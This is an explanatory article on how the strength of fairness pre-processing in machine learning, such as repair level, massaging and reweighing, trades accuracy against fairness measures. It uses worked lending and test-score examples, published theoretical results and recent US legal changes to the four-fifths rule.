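# How the strength of data pre-processing trades accuracy against fairness

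## What pre-processing changes, and how its results are measured

Pre-processing methods change a dataset before it is used to train a machine-learning model, so that the model treats groups of people more equally. For example, a lender may want to train a model on years of past decisions in which its loan officers approved applicants from one group more readily than applicants from another. A model that imitates those decisions well will imitate the favouritism too. The lender can alter the records first, and most methods let it choose how much. Small changes leave much of the bias in place, but large ones may destroy information the model needs to tell a good loan from a bad one.

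The simplest change is to delete the protected attribute, the characteristic (such as sex or race) that defines the groups the lender compares. Deletion often does little, because other columns contain much of the same information. Suppose two groups, A and B, sent in equal numbers of applications, and the officers approved 80% of A and 40% of B. Suppose 85% of A's applicants live in the north of the city and 85% of B's live in the south. The lender deletes the group column and keeps the district. Past approval rates are then 74% in the north and 46% in the south. A model that uses only the district, and predicts the more common past decision in each applicant's district, approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. It therefore approves 85% of A and 15% of B, which widens the gap from 40 percentage points to 70 even though the group column is gone. Kamiran and Calders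 (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call the bias that remains after such a deletion the redlining effect.

They also describe a harder case, in which a bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage if the applicant lost their job. If family support correlates with ethnicity, using ethnicity would improve the bank's estimate of risk, but doing so is still illegal. Removing that information makes the estimate less accurate. For the lender with the prejudiced loan officers, much of the lost "accuracy" may be accuracy at reproducing their prejudice, and Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, remark that such a loss may be the desired result. Records of past decisions look the same in both cases, which is one reason people disagree about how much accuracy fairness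 requires giving up.

### Before, during or after training

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications and groups bias mitigation methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training procedure, for example by adding a penalty for unequal outcomes to the quantity the model minimises. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group. In-processing was the most common, with 212 publications, followed by pre-processing with 123 and post-processing with 56. These counts overlap because 70 publications combined stages or tried several.

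Pre-processing suits people who control the data but not the model. A statistics office that publishes a dataset can't control the models others train on it, so it has to make any correction before release. A lender that rents a closed scoring product can choose which records to train it on but can't change how it learns. Pre-processing is also practical for people who control both, because, as Kamiran and Calders point out, they can use standard tools to build a classifier from the corrected data. Feldman and colleagues reported higher accuracy than competing fairness procedures at any given level of fairness, and thought this was probably because their method allows the use of any strong classifier.

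The drawback of pre-processing is that it affects the model's decisions only indirectly. Equal approval rates in the training data do not guarantee equal approval rates from the model, so researchers have to measure the model's predictions separately. In their experiments, Kamiran and Calders altered only the training data and tested every classifier on unaltered records.

A method has four things it can change:

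- Labels: massaging switches the recorded outcome of selected people until both groups have the same share of favourable outcomes.
- Weights: reweighing leaves every record as it is and makes some count for more in training, so that group and outcome become independent.
- Feature values: repair methods shift columns such as income or test score until the groups' distributions resemble each other.
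- The protected attribute: suppression drops it, usually together with the columns that correlate with it most.

A method's strength parameter is a number that sets how much it changes the data, from no change to the fullest correction the method can make. In methods that move the groups' feature distributions closer together, this parameter is usually called the repair level, written λ. At λ = 0 the data are unchanged, and at λ = 1, called full repair, the features have the same distribution in every group. A sweep is an experiment that repeats training and testing at a series of strength settings, and plotting its accuracy and fairness results gives a trade-off curve.

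### Six measures from one table

Both axes of that curve need defining, and the choice of definitions matters. The following invented results are for a lending model tested on 100 applicants from each group, assuming the outcome of every loan is known.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 42 |
| Would repay, refused | 8 | 18 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 12 | 34 |
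| Total | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. The model's decisions were right for 72 + 12 people in A and 42 + 34 in B, which is 160 of 200, or 80%.

The balanced error rate averages the error rates in the two outcome classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The model refused 26 of the 140 people who would repay (18.6%) and approved 14 of the 60 who would default (23.3%), so its balanced error rate is 21%.

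The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 80% in A and 48% in B. The selection ratio, which many papers call disparate impact (DI), is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's, or 48/80 = 0.60. The parity gap is the difference between the two rates, or 80 − 48 = 32 percentage points. The ratio and the gap can give very different impressions when selection rates are low. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5.

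The equalised odds gap compares the groups' approval rates separately for people who would repay and people who would default. The true positive rate, the share of would-be repayers the model approves, is 72/80 = 90% in A and 42/60 = 70% in B, a gap of 20 points. The false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters it approves, is 8/20 = 40% in A and 6/40 = 15% in B, a gap of 25 points. Papers that report a single number usually use the larger gap or the average of the two.

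Two extreme models, scored on the same 200 people, show how these numbers pull against each other.

| | Model in the table | Approves everyone | Predicts perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| Balanced error rate | 21% | 50% | 0% |
| Selection ratio | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Parity gap | 32 points | 0 | 20 points |
| Equalised odds gap (true positives, false positives) | 20 and 25 points | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

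Approving everyone is perfectly fair by all three group measures but useless to a lender. Accuracy drops only to 70%, because most applicants repay anyway. The balanced error rate is a better warning, because at 50% it is no better than tossing a coin. The perfect model makes no mistakes, so its equalised odds gap is zero, but its parity gap is 20 points because 80 people in A would repay and only 60 in B. Any method that closes that gap must make the model wrong about somebody. If the recorded outcomes are themselves biased, though, the "perfect" model only reproduces that bias. Accuracy and the equalised odds gap are then unreliable too, unlike the selection ratio and the parity gap, which don't use the recorded outcomes.

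Real lenders have a further difficulty that the table hides: they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Feldman and colleagues also use the balanced error rate to measure how well an applicant's group can be guessed from the remaining columns, which bears directly on the redlining problem. If no guess does better than chance (a balanced error rate of 50%), then no model that uses only those columns can treat the groups very differently. They also relate this error to the selection ratio. Suppose the disadvantaged group, B, has a selection rate of β and the ratio is exactly 0.8, so that group A's rate is 1.25β. Guessing "A" for everyone who was approved and "B" for everyone who was refused is wrong for a share β of group B and a share 1 − 1.25β of group A, which average to 1/2 − β/8. For the same β, a lower error means a ratio below 0.8. For the model in the table,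 β is 0.48, so the threshold is 44%. Guessing from its decisions gives an error of (48% + 20%)/2 = 34%, which is below the threshold.

An auditor can look for such a predictor in the data without seeing the lender's model. The test weakens as β shrinks, because the threshold rises towards 50%, where a real leak is hard to tell from chance.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 in that argument comes from US employment practice. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to California guidance from 1972 and found no official justification for the number. According to one recollection of the drafting, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%, and it meant that enforcement staff, who weren't able to run statistical tests, didn't have to. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission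 (EEOC), adopted it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

Under the EEOC's codified text (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will "generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact. The same paragraph says that smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and that larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers. For example, if an employer hires four of five men and three of five women, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would have made it 1.

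Feldman and colleagues turned this rule of thumb into a formula, which they present as a generalisation of the EEOC's rule. It defines a dataset as having disparate impact when the selection ratio is 0.8 or less. Watkins and Chen object that the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns practices that are neutral in form but fall harder on one group, also involves a relevant comparison population, a causal link and a defence of business necessity. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. The formula also differs from the Guidelines in how it compares groups. The Guidelines compare every group with whichever group has the highest rate, while the formula fixes in advance which group goes in the denominator. If a correction overshoots and the ratio rises to 1.4, the formula does not classify this as disparate impact. The same result fails under the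 Guidelines, because the formerly advantaged group's selection rate is now only 71% of the other group's.

The rule's legal standing weakened during 2026. On 9 June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they would hold employers liable for unequal effects without regard to the employers' likely intent. The opinion does not have the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), so employers can still face disparate-impact claims. The Office of Personnel Management has since removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but it had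 not issued the rule when the National Law Review described the plan.

In the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even race-neutral steps amount to intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. If courts accept this argument, an employer who repairs training data to raise one group's selection rate could face a claim from the other group.

The four-fifths rule has only ever applied to lenders by analogy. Watkins and Chen found no mention of it in the federal fair-lending regulations they checked. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, due to take effect on 21 July, that ends disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports. Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms sued to overturn the rule in May, according to Consumer Finance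 Monitor. Disparate-impact claims over home loans can still be brought under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws recognise them too. Research papers still use 0.8 as a threshold, but it is safest to treat it as only a convenient reference point.

### Three datasets that recur

Most experiments on strength settings use a few public datasets, whose flaws affect how well the results generalize. One of these datasets, Adult, comes from 1994 US census data and covers 48,842 people, or 45,222 in studies that drop incomplete rows. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is usually sex, sometimes race.

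The COMPAS dataset is named after software that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data from Broward County, Florida. The two-year file has 7,214 defendants, of whom many studies keep 6,172 after filtering. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, usually with race as the protected attribute. The favourable prediction is "no", which is easy to get backwards when reading a selection rate.

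The German credit dataset is the closest to the lender's problem and by far the smallest. It contains 1,000 loan applicants, each classed as a good or bad credit risk, with sex or age as the protected attribute. If 30% of them are held back for testing, one changed decision moves accuracy by a third of a percentage point.

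## Mathematical results on the cost of each step towards parity

In the worked example above, even a lending model that predicts perfectly has a parity gap of 20 percentage points. To close it, the lender has to approve people in B who would default, refuse people in A who would repay, or do some of each. Because the groups are the same size, each option takes 20 wrong decisions, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%.

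### A straight line for perfect predictions

The choice matters when the groups differ in size. Suppose A has 300 applicants and B has 100. One extra approval in B raises B's selection rate by a full point, but one extra refusal in A lowers A's rate by only a third of a point. Closing a 20-point gap therefore takes 20 wrong decisions in B or 60 in A. The cheapest correction makes all its mistakes in the smaller group. If α is the advantaged group's share of the population, then

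loss of accuracy = min(α, 1 − α) × reduction in the parity gap.

Here that is 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, or 20 wrong decisions out of 400.

Kamiran and Calders prove that no classifier can do better. Approving someone in B who would default and refusing someone in A who would repay are the only two kinds of mistake that narrow the gap. The other two kinds widen it and also reduce accuracy, so the best classifier never makes them. The line continues past parity, so a correction that overshoots and makes B the advantaged group keeps losing accuracy at the same rate.

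Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, credits the straight-line trade-off to earlier work by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy and revisits it on the Adult census data. In that data, high incomes are 19.9 points more common among men than among women, and Žliobaitė's figures imply that about 32.5% of the people are women. Predicting high incomes for enough women who don't have them achieves parity with the fewest errors. This lowers accuracy by 0.325 × 19.9, or about 6.5 points, which is roughly 3,200 wrong predictions among 48,842 people. Predicting a low income for everyone would also achieve parity, but with an accuracy of only 75.3%.

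A bank with money for a fixed number of loans must refuse someone in A for each extra person it approves in B. Kamiran and Calders show that the loss in accuracy is then 2α(1 − α) times the reduction in the gap, which comes to 8.7 points for full parity on Adult. Žliobaitė recommends comparing a classifier with one that approves the same share of people at random. On Adult, random approval would be right 62.8% of the time. A perfect model beats that by 37.2 points, and full parity removes 23% of this advantage.

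Correcting an imperfect model loses less accuracy than correcting a perfect one, because some of the decisions that the lender changes were already wrong. Kamiran and Calders consider a classifier that is right with probability q and a correction that picks at random which decisions to change within a group. Each change loses a correct decision with probability q and gains one with probability 1 − q, for an average loss of 2q − 1. The trade-off is still a straight line, but its slope is multiplied by 2q − 1. At 80% accuracy, each step towards parity loses 60% as much accuracy as it would with a perfect model.

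That formula gives the average loss over all the datasets on which a classifier could have the same accuracy and the same gap, and the loss on a particular dataset can be far from that average. For example, the imperfect lending model in the earlier table has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 32 points, so the formula gives a loss of 0.6 × 0.5 × 32 = 9.6 points. Approving 32 of B's 52 refused applicants at random would lose only 4.9 points, because 18 of the 52 would have repaid. Refusing 32 of A's 80 approved applicants at random would lose 12.8 points, because 72 of the 80 would repay.

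### Why the line bends when outcomes are uncertain

The lender can do better than choosing at random, because most classifiers give each applicant a score. Let η (eta) be the probability that an applicant with certain features would repay. Approving this applicant is right with probability η, and refusing is right with probability 1 − η. The most accurate policy approves everyone whose η is above ½, and reversing one of its decisions reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2η − 1|. The reduction is 0.90 for an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying but only 0.04 for one with a 52% chance, so a lender who refuses a hundred applicants of the second kind makes about four fewer correct decisions.

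Kamiran and Calders make this argument without mathematics, but it can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose every value of η from 0 to 1 is equally common in one group. The most accurate policy approves half the group. To raise the selection rate by δ, the lender lowers the cut-off from ½ to ½ − δ. Each additional approval reduces expected accuracy by almost nothing at the top of that range and by 2δ at the bottom, for an average of δ. Since the additional approvals make up a share δ of the group, the total loss is δ × δ = δ². Raising the selection rate by 10 points lowers the group's accuracy by 1 point, and raising it by 20 points lowers accuracy by 4.

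The loss depends on how many people are near the cut-off. If twice as many people have values of η around ½, the lender doesn't have to move the cut-off as far, and the loss halves. With a perfect model, every η is 0 or 1, so nobody is near the cut-off. Each change then makes one correct decision wrong, and the loss again follows a straight line.

In this example, two groups are the same size, and η is uniform from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. A cut-off of ½ approves 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B, and is right 71.25% of the time. Raising A's cut-off to 0.6 and lowering B's to 0.4 approves 50% of each group. This reverses one decision in eight, all for applicants whose η is within 0.1 of ½. The table compares this correction with the same correction to a model that predicts each person's outcome perfectly. That model starts with a 20-point approval gap, because 60% of A and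 40% of B would repay.

| Share of the gap removed | Accuracy using probabilities | Accuracy of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25% | 100% |
| A quarter | 71.17% | 97.5% |
| Half | 70.94% | 95% |
| Three quarters | 70.55% | 92.5% |
| All | 70.00% | 90% |

Full parity lowers accuracy by 1.25 points when the lender knows only the probability of each outcome, and by 10 points when it can predict every outcome. With probabilities, the last quarter of the correction lowers accuracy seven times as much as the first. Making the whole correction in group B would lower accuracy by 2.5 points, twice as much as splitting it between the groups, because the lender would have to approve applicants much further from the cut-off.

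Kamiran and Calders tested the argument on census income data with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a naive Bayes classifier. For all three, moving the cut-offs gave considerably better results than changing decisions at random. Massaging applies the same idea to training data by switching the labels of the people closest to the boundary first. In Žliobaitė's experiment on Adult, massaging reduced the gap of a logistic regression from 17.6 to 6.9 points, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.5%. By the averaged formula, random changes would have lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points for the same reduction, instead of 1.4. The comparison is rough, because massaging also raised the overall share of positive predictions from 20.1% to 22.1%, and Žliobaitė warns that accuracy and the gap both change when that share does.

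### An exact curve for predicted scores

In *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) derive the exact trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness for models that predict a number, such as a salary or a credit score. They measure the accuracy lost to a correction as the average squared difference between the corrected predictions and the best possible ones. They measure unfairness using the Wasserstein distance, which compares two groups' predictions rank by rank, from lowest to highest, and takes the root mean square of the differences. Unfairness is the average squared distance from each group to a common distribution that lies between them.

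The best predictor that satisfies parity finds a person's rank within their own group and gives them the weighted average of the scores at that rank across all groups. By an earlier theorem, switching to this predictor increases squared error by exactly the initial amount of unfairness.

Chzhen and Schreuder then study partial corrections, which move every prediction a fraction t of the way from its original value to its fair value. This adds t² times as much squared error as the full correction. The groups end up at 1 − t times their original distance from the common distribution, so (1 − t)² of the unfairness remains. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that no other predictor with the same unfairness has a smaller error. The corrections from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore form the Pareto frontier, the set of predictors for which reducing either error or unfairness means increasing the other.

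For example, suppose two groups of equal size have average predicted scores of 60 and 50, and the scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The fair predictor subtracts 5 points from every score in the first group and adds 5 to every score in the second, which raises the mean squared error by 25. The last column of the table assumes that a lender approves everyone who scores at least 55.

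| t | Share of the full cost | Unfairness left | Gap in average score | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 6.25% | 56.25% | 7.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.29 | 8.6% | 50% | 7.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 56.25% | 6.25% | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

Halving the unfairness causes less than 9% of the accuracy loss that full parity would cause. This share is small partly because the unfairness measure is squared, so halving it only reduces the gap in average score from 10 to 7.1, and the parity gap at the lender's cut-off from 38 points to 28. Halving the gap in average score causes a quarter of the full accuracy loss. Reaching a selection ratio of 0.8 takes a t of about 0.72, which causes 52% of the full loss.

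The curve also applies when developers build the fairness goal into training. Minimising the squared error plus k times the unfairness gives the partial correction with t = k/(1 + k). A penalty of k = 1 makes half of the full correction and k = 3 makes three quarters of it, so each equal increase in k adds less correction than the one before.

At every t, people keep their order within their own group, and the weighted average of all predictions stays the same. If each group's weight is its share of the population, a small group's predictions move further than a large group's. With equal weights, two groups meet halfway.

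The results above assume that the developer knows the best possible predictions, but in practice these must be estimated from a finite sample. Chzhen and Schreuder show that any method that reliably meets the fairness target has an error at least as large as the larger of two quantities: the error from estimating with limited data, and the error added by meeting the fairness target, which is t² times the original unfairness. More data reduces only the first. They also study a linear model in which each group has its own constant offset. Plugging estimated offsets into the exact formula does not guarantee that the result meets the target, so their method shrinks the offsets somewhat more than the formula does.

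### From predictions back to data

Chzhen and Schreuder correct a model's predictions, whereas pre-processing makes the correction before the model exists. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, connect the two approaches. They first prove that the frontier is a straight line in unsquared units, where making a fraction t of the correction causes a fraction t of the full correction's accuracy loss and leaves 1 − t of the disparity. Squaring both axes turns this line into Chzhen and Schreuder's curve, so a bend in a plotted trade-off can come entirely from the choice of units.

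Their pre-processing method has two steps. The first shifts and linearly rescales the features separately in each group until all groups have the same averages, variances and correlations. Making the features more similar is meant to leave less room for unequal decisions, and del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) prove in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* that any classifier's selection ratio has a minimum that rises as the groups' feature distributions get closer. The second step transforms the recorded outcomes in a similar way, so that a model trained on them will make predictions with the same average and spread in every group.

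The second step works before training because the transformations are linear. A model of this kind estimates the average outcome for people with given features. Shifting and rescaling outcomes before averaging them gives the same result as doing so afterwards. The developer can therefore take the transformation that would have corrected the predictions and apply it to the training outcomes.

Xu and Strohmer prove that, if every group's data are normally distributed, the fully transformed data are optimal among the representations that meet their parity condition. For other data, the method equalises averages, variances and correlations but can miss other differences, such as in the shape of the tails. The theory is weaker for partial corrections. Moving features and outcomes a fraction t of the way changes both how much information the features carry and how the groups compare, and the unsquared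 frontier doesn't cover that combination. They present the result as an estimate of the frontier.

The correction was tested on Adult, COMPAS, law students' grades and crime rates in US communities. On Adult and COMPAS, the full correction brought selection rates close to equal, and the models still ranked people relatively well. On the law school data, a linear regression with the correction took 0.8 seconds and performed similarly to an existing method that corrects the predictions exactly, which took about 6,400 seconds. The trade-off curves for neural networks were jagged. Each setting of t requires training a new network, and training is partly random, so small bumps in these curves may mean nothing.

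Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, take an already trained classifier and work out the least discrimination that any pre-processing of its inputs could achieve. Their pre-processor randomly replaces a person's features with other possible features before they reach the classifier. The designer chooses the replacement probabilities to minimise discrimination, subject to a limit on "distortion", which here means the average error of the final predictions against the true outcomes, not how much the data changed.

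The lowest achievable discrimination provably falls steadily as the limit on errors rises, until it reaches zero. The curve is convex, so each further increase in errors of the same size reduces discrimination by the same amount as the last or less. The core of the proof is a random choice between two pre-processors. Suppose one gives 20% errors and a discrimination of 0.30, and another gives 26% errors and 0.04. Tossing a coin for each person to choose between them gives 23% errors and a discrimination of at most 0.17. The best pre-processor with 23% errors must do at least as well, so the curve can never bulge above the straight line between two of its points. A developer whose own sweep of one fixed classifier has such a bulge can remove it with the same kind of random choice.

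For yes-or-no decisions, total variation depends on the difference between the groups' rates. When discrimination is measured this way, the curve consists of straight segments joined at corners, and the designer can find the optimum efficiently with linear programming.

If the original classifier is a poor fit, changing its inputs can at first reduce its errors as well as its discrimination. Khodadadian and colleagues also find that, under fairly mild conditions, a pre-processor with access to each person's group can achieve fewer errors than any adjustment of the classifier's outputs. But the designer has to know the classifier in advance, and a statistics office that publishes data for anyone to use doesn't know which classifier will be applied to it.

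### What each result needs

The straight line, the near-threshold argument and Chzhen and Schreuder's curve all allow the decision to depend on a person's group, as it did when the lender in the worked example used a cut-off of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Kamiran and Calders consider this undesirable in practice, and treat their theoretical results as upper limits that a method without access to the group at decision time can only approach. A model trained on massaged or reweighed data usually has no group column, so it can raise B's selection rate only through columns that correlate with group. It will also approve some people in A who share those features, and fail to approve some of the borderline applicants in B. Xu and Strohmer's model doesn't use the group directly, but their transformation does, so someone still has to know a new applicant's group to prepare the data.

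Knowing the distributions matters most near the cut-off, where changing a decision loses the least accuracy. If a model's estimates of η are 0.1 too high for the people just below ½, each approval there loses, on average, 0.2 more correct decisions than the lender expects. Such errors are more likely in the smaller group, which has less data, and the straight-line formula puts all the changes in that group.

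Chzhen and Schreuder also require predictions to vary smoothly, with no large clusters of people on the same score. A small decision tree breaks this condition because it gives everyone in the same branch an identical score. A small change in the cut-off may then change no decisions, or change the decision for a whole branch at once.

The assumption that the labels are correct is the hardest to check. Kamiran and Calders defend measuring accuracy against the recorded labels even when these may be biased, because any alternative would mean assuming which records are wrong. But if loan officers in the 200-person example wrongly recorded 20 good applicants in B as bad, approving them would lower measured accuracy by 10 points while making the decisions more accurate. Refusing 20 good applicants in A would also lower measured accuracy by 10 points, but it would make the decisions less accurate.

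Most of these losses of accuracy are specific to parity. A perfect model has an equalised odds gap of zero however much the groups' repayment rates differ, so a lender with such a model can aim for equalised odds without losing accuracy. With an imperfect model, aiming for equalised odds can also reduce accuracy. Khodadadian and colleagues use equalised odds as their main measure, and their curve is convex for this measure, as it is for parity.

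## What a given strength setting does to the data

A developer who pre-processes data chooses a strength setting, such as λ = 0.5, and sees the resulting parity gap and number of wrong decisions only after altering the records and training a model. Depending on the method, the setting may control how far each value moves, how many records change or how much noise is added to a column. Equal steps in the setting therefore rarely produce equal changes in fairness, and 0.5 can be a much stronger correction in one method than in another.

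### Repairing a column by rank

Feldman and colleagues illustrate their repair method with invented test scores. Women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100. Men's scores have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, so men are the disadvantaged group here. A college that accepts everyone who scores at least 500 would admit 69% of the women and 2% of the men.

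The repair works on one numerical column at a time:

1. Find the person's rank u, which is the share of their own group that scores no higher than they do.
2. Look up the score at rank u in every group.
3. Replace the person's score with the median of those scores.

Write F(y) for the rank of score y within the person's own group, and Q₁(u), Q₂(u) and so on for the scores at rank u in each group. The repaired score y* is then

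y* = median of Q₁(u), Q₂(u), …, where u = F(y).

With two groups, the median is the midpoint. A man who scores 500 is two standard deviations above the men's mean, and a woman at the same rank scores 750, so both receive 625. (Feldman and colleagues call this rank the 95th percentile, but on a bell curve it is nearly the 98th.) Repeating this at every rank gives both groups a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. The college now admits 37% of each group. People keep their order within their own group, and the recorded outcomes do not change, so a model can still learn which scores go with success.

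Real groups differ in size, so their ranks don't line up exactly. Feldman and colleagues use the size of the smallest group as the number of ranks. If that group has 100 members and another has 1,000, the method divides the larger group into 100 buckets of ten and uses the median of each bucket, so ten people with different scores can end up with the same score.

Columns such as occupation have no natural order, so their values can't be ranked. Feldman and colleagues removed these columns before repairing the data. In a sweep prepared this way, the columns are missing even at λ = 0, so the curve doesn't show any accuracy lost by removing them.

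Repairing each column separately also leaves differences between groups in how the columns are related. Suppose people with high incomes tend to have high savings in group A but low savings in group B. After full repair, incomes have the same distribution in both groups, and so do savings, but a model that uses both columns can still predict which group a person belongs to.

The method can rank people within groups other than the protected groups. Feldman and colleagues compare their approach to the Texas rule that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university. The rule ranks students within their school, and school correlates with race. To repair for sex and race together, a developer can rank people within each combination of the two.

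### Stopping part of the way

Because full repair is likely to reduce accuracy, Feldman and colleagues offer two partial versions. Geometric repair moves every value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value:

y(λ) = (1 − λ)y + λy*.

At λ = 0.5, the man with 500 receives 562.5. Feldman and colleagues prove that this repair moves each group's distribution exactly a fraction λ of the distance to the common one. The distance is the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which values have to change to turn one distribution into the other. People also keep their order within their group.

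Combinatorial repair moves a value in steps through those that occur in the column. Suppose the recorded incomes are 20, 25, 30, 60 and 100 thousand dollars, and full repair would raise someone from 20 to 100. At λ = 0.5, geometric repair gives this person 60, while combinatorial repair moves them two of the four steps, to 30. Every repaired value therefore already occurs in the data, which helps with columns such as the number of children. However, two people in the same group can swap ranks. Feldman and colleagues also only conjecture that fairness improves steadily as λ rises.

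del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair, which replaces some records completely and leaves the others alone:

y(λ) = y* with probability λ, and y with probability 1 − λ.

A single random draw determines whether a whole record is replaced. At λ = 0.5, about half of the men with 500 receive 625 and the rest keep 500. A man with 490 whose record is replaced gets 610 and overtakes the men left at 500, which the college might find hard to explain to an applicant.

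### Equal steps in λ, unequal steps in fairness

The table shows the results of geometric and random repair on the test scores, with the college's cut-off kept at 500. The selection ratio is the men's admission rate divided by the women's.

| λ | Women and men admitted, geometric | Ratio, geometric | Women and men admitted, random | Ratio, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69%, 2% | 0.03 | 69%, 2% | 0.03 |
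| 0.5 | 56%, 16% | 0.29 | 53%, 20% | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 45%, 28% | 0.63 | 43%, 30% | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 41%, 33% | 0.80 | 40%, 33% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 37%, 37% | 1.00 | 37%, 37% | 1.00 |

Under geometric repair, the first half of the scale raises the ratio by about 0.25 and the second half by 0.71, with the last tenth adding 0.20. The ratio rises slowly at first because most men start far below 500, so a modest shift takes few of them past it. A developer who chose λ = 0.5 expecting it to be "half fair" would still admit women at more than three times the rate of men.

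The effect of random repair is easier to predict than that of geometric repair. The replaced records have the same distribution in both groups, so they add nothing to the parity gap, and the gap at any fixed cut-off is 1 − λ times the original. Here it falls from 67 points to 33, 13, 7 and 0, compared with 40, 17, 8 and 0 under geometric repair. With random repair, equal increases in λ reduce the parity gap by equal amounts, but they still change the selection ratio by unequal amounts.

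The selection ratio also depends on how selective the college is. If it admits only people who score at least 600, λ = 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.52 under geometric repair and 0.58 under random repair. A statistics office that publishes data repaired to λ = 0.9 can't tell its users what ratio to expect, because it doesn't know their cut-offs. A model trained on repaired scores will also have its own cut-off, which may change with λ.

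### Groups that stay distinguishable

del Barrio and colleagues object to geometric repair because it can leave two groups perfectly distinguishable at high settings of λ. In their example, one group's values are spread evenly between K and K + 1, and the other's between −K − 1 and −K. Take K = 2, so that the groups occupy the ranges from 2 to 3 and from −3 to −2. Full repair would give both the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Geometric repair slides each group towards that range without changing its width. The centres are 5 apart at first and 5(1 − λ) apart after the repair, and each range is 1 wide, so the two don't overlap until λ exceeds 0.8.

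For other values of K, the threshold is 2K/(2K + 1). With K = 10, it is above 0.95. Below the threshold, each repaired value reveals which group the person belongs to, so a sufficiently flexible model can undo the repair and make the same decisions it would have made on the original data. Sweeping λ with such a model would show no change in accuracy or fairness until λ passed the threshold.

Geometric repair controls how far values move, while fairness depends on how much the groups overlap. del Barrio and colleagues measure overlap with the total variation distance, the largest gap in selection rates that any decision rule could produce from the data. In their example, geometric repair at strength λ leaves a distance of (1 − λ)(2K + 1), or 1 if that is smaller. Random repair leaves a distance of at most 1 − λ in any dataset. For K = 2 and λ = 0.8, the largest possible gap is 100 percentage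 points after geometric repair and at most 20 after random repair.

This bound also guarantees a minimum selection ratio. If the disadvantaged group's selection rate is a, its ratio after random repair is at least a/(a + 1 − λ). With a = 30% and λ = 0.9, the ratio is at least 0.75, whatever model the lender uses. With a = 5%, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.33, so the guarantee is weak for highly selective decisions.

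The objection matters less when the groups already overlap. For the test scores, the largest gap any rule could produce falls from 71 points in the original data to 40 after geometric repair and 35 after random repair, both at λ = 0.5. A single column rarely separates two groups completely, but many columns together can come close even when the groups overlap in each one.

### How much accuracy full repair can lose

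For a fixed classifier, the error on randomly repaired data is a weighted average:

error at λ = (1 − λ) × error on the original data + λ × error on the fully repaired data.

If the classifier is right 85% of the time on original records and 80% of the time on fully repaired ones, its accuracy at λ = 0.5 is 82.5%. Retraining at each setting changes this slightly. Two classifiers, one for each kind of record, could reach the weighted average of the best accuracies at λ = 0 and λ = 1. A single classifier that can't tell which records were repaired can match that average at best. The best accuracy under random repair therefore lies on or below the straight line between those two accuracies.

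del Barrio and colleagues also bound the loss at the far end. They compare the best classifier that sees only fully repaired data with the best classifier that sees the original data and each person's group. The additional error is at most

2√2 × L × √(average squared distance that the repair moves a record).

L limits how much the probability of a good outcome can change, within either group, when a feature changes by one unit.

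If equal numbers of women and men took the test, the average squared distance is 75² + 25² = 6,250, because the repair shifts each group's mean by 75 points and changes its standard deviation by 25. The square root is 79 points. If ten more points of score never change the chance of success by more than one percentage point, L is 0.001, and full repair lowers accuracy by at most 22 percentage points. If ten more points can change the chance by up to five percentage points, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and is useless. Even the 22-point limit is loose, and the real loss may be far smaller.

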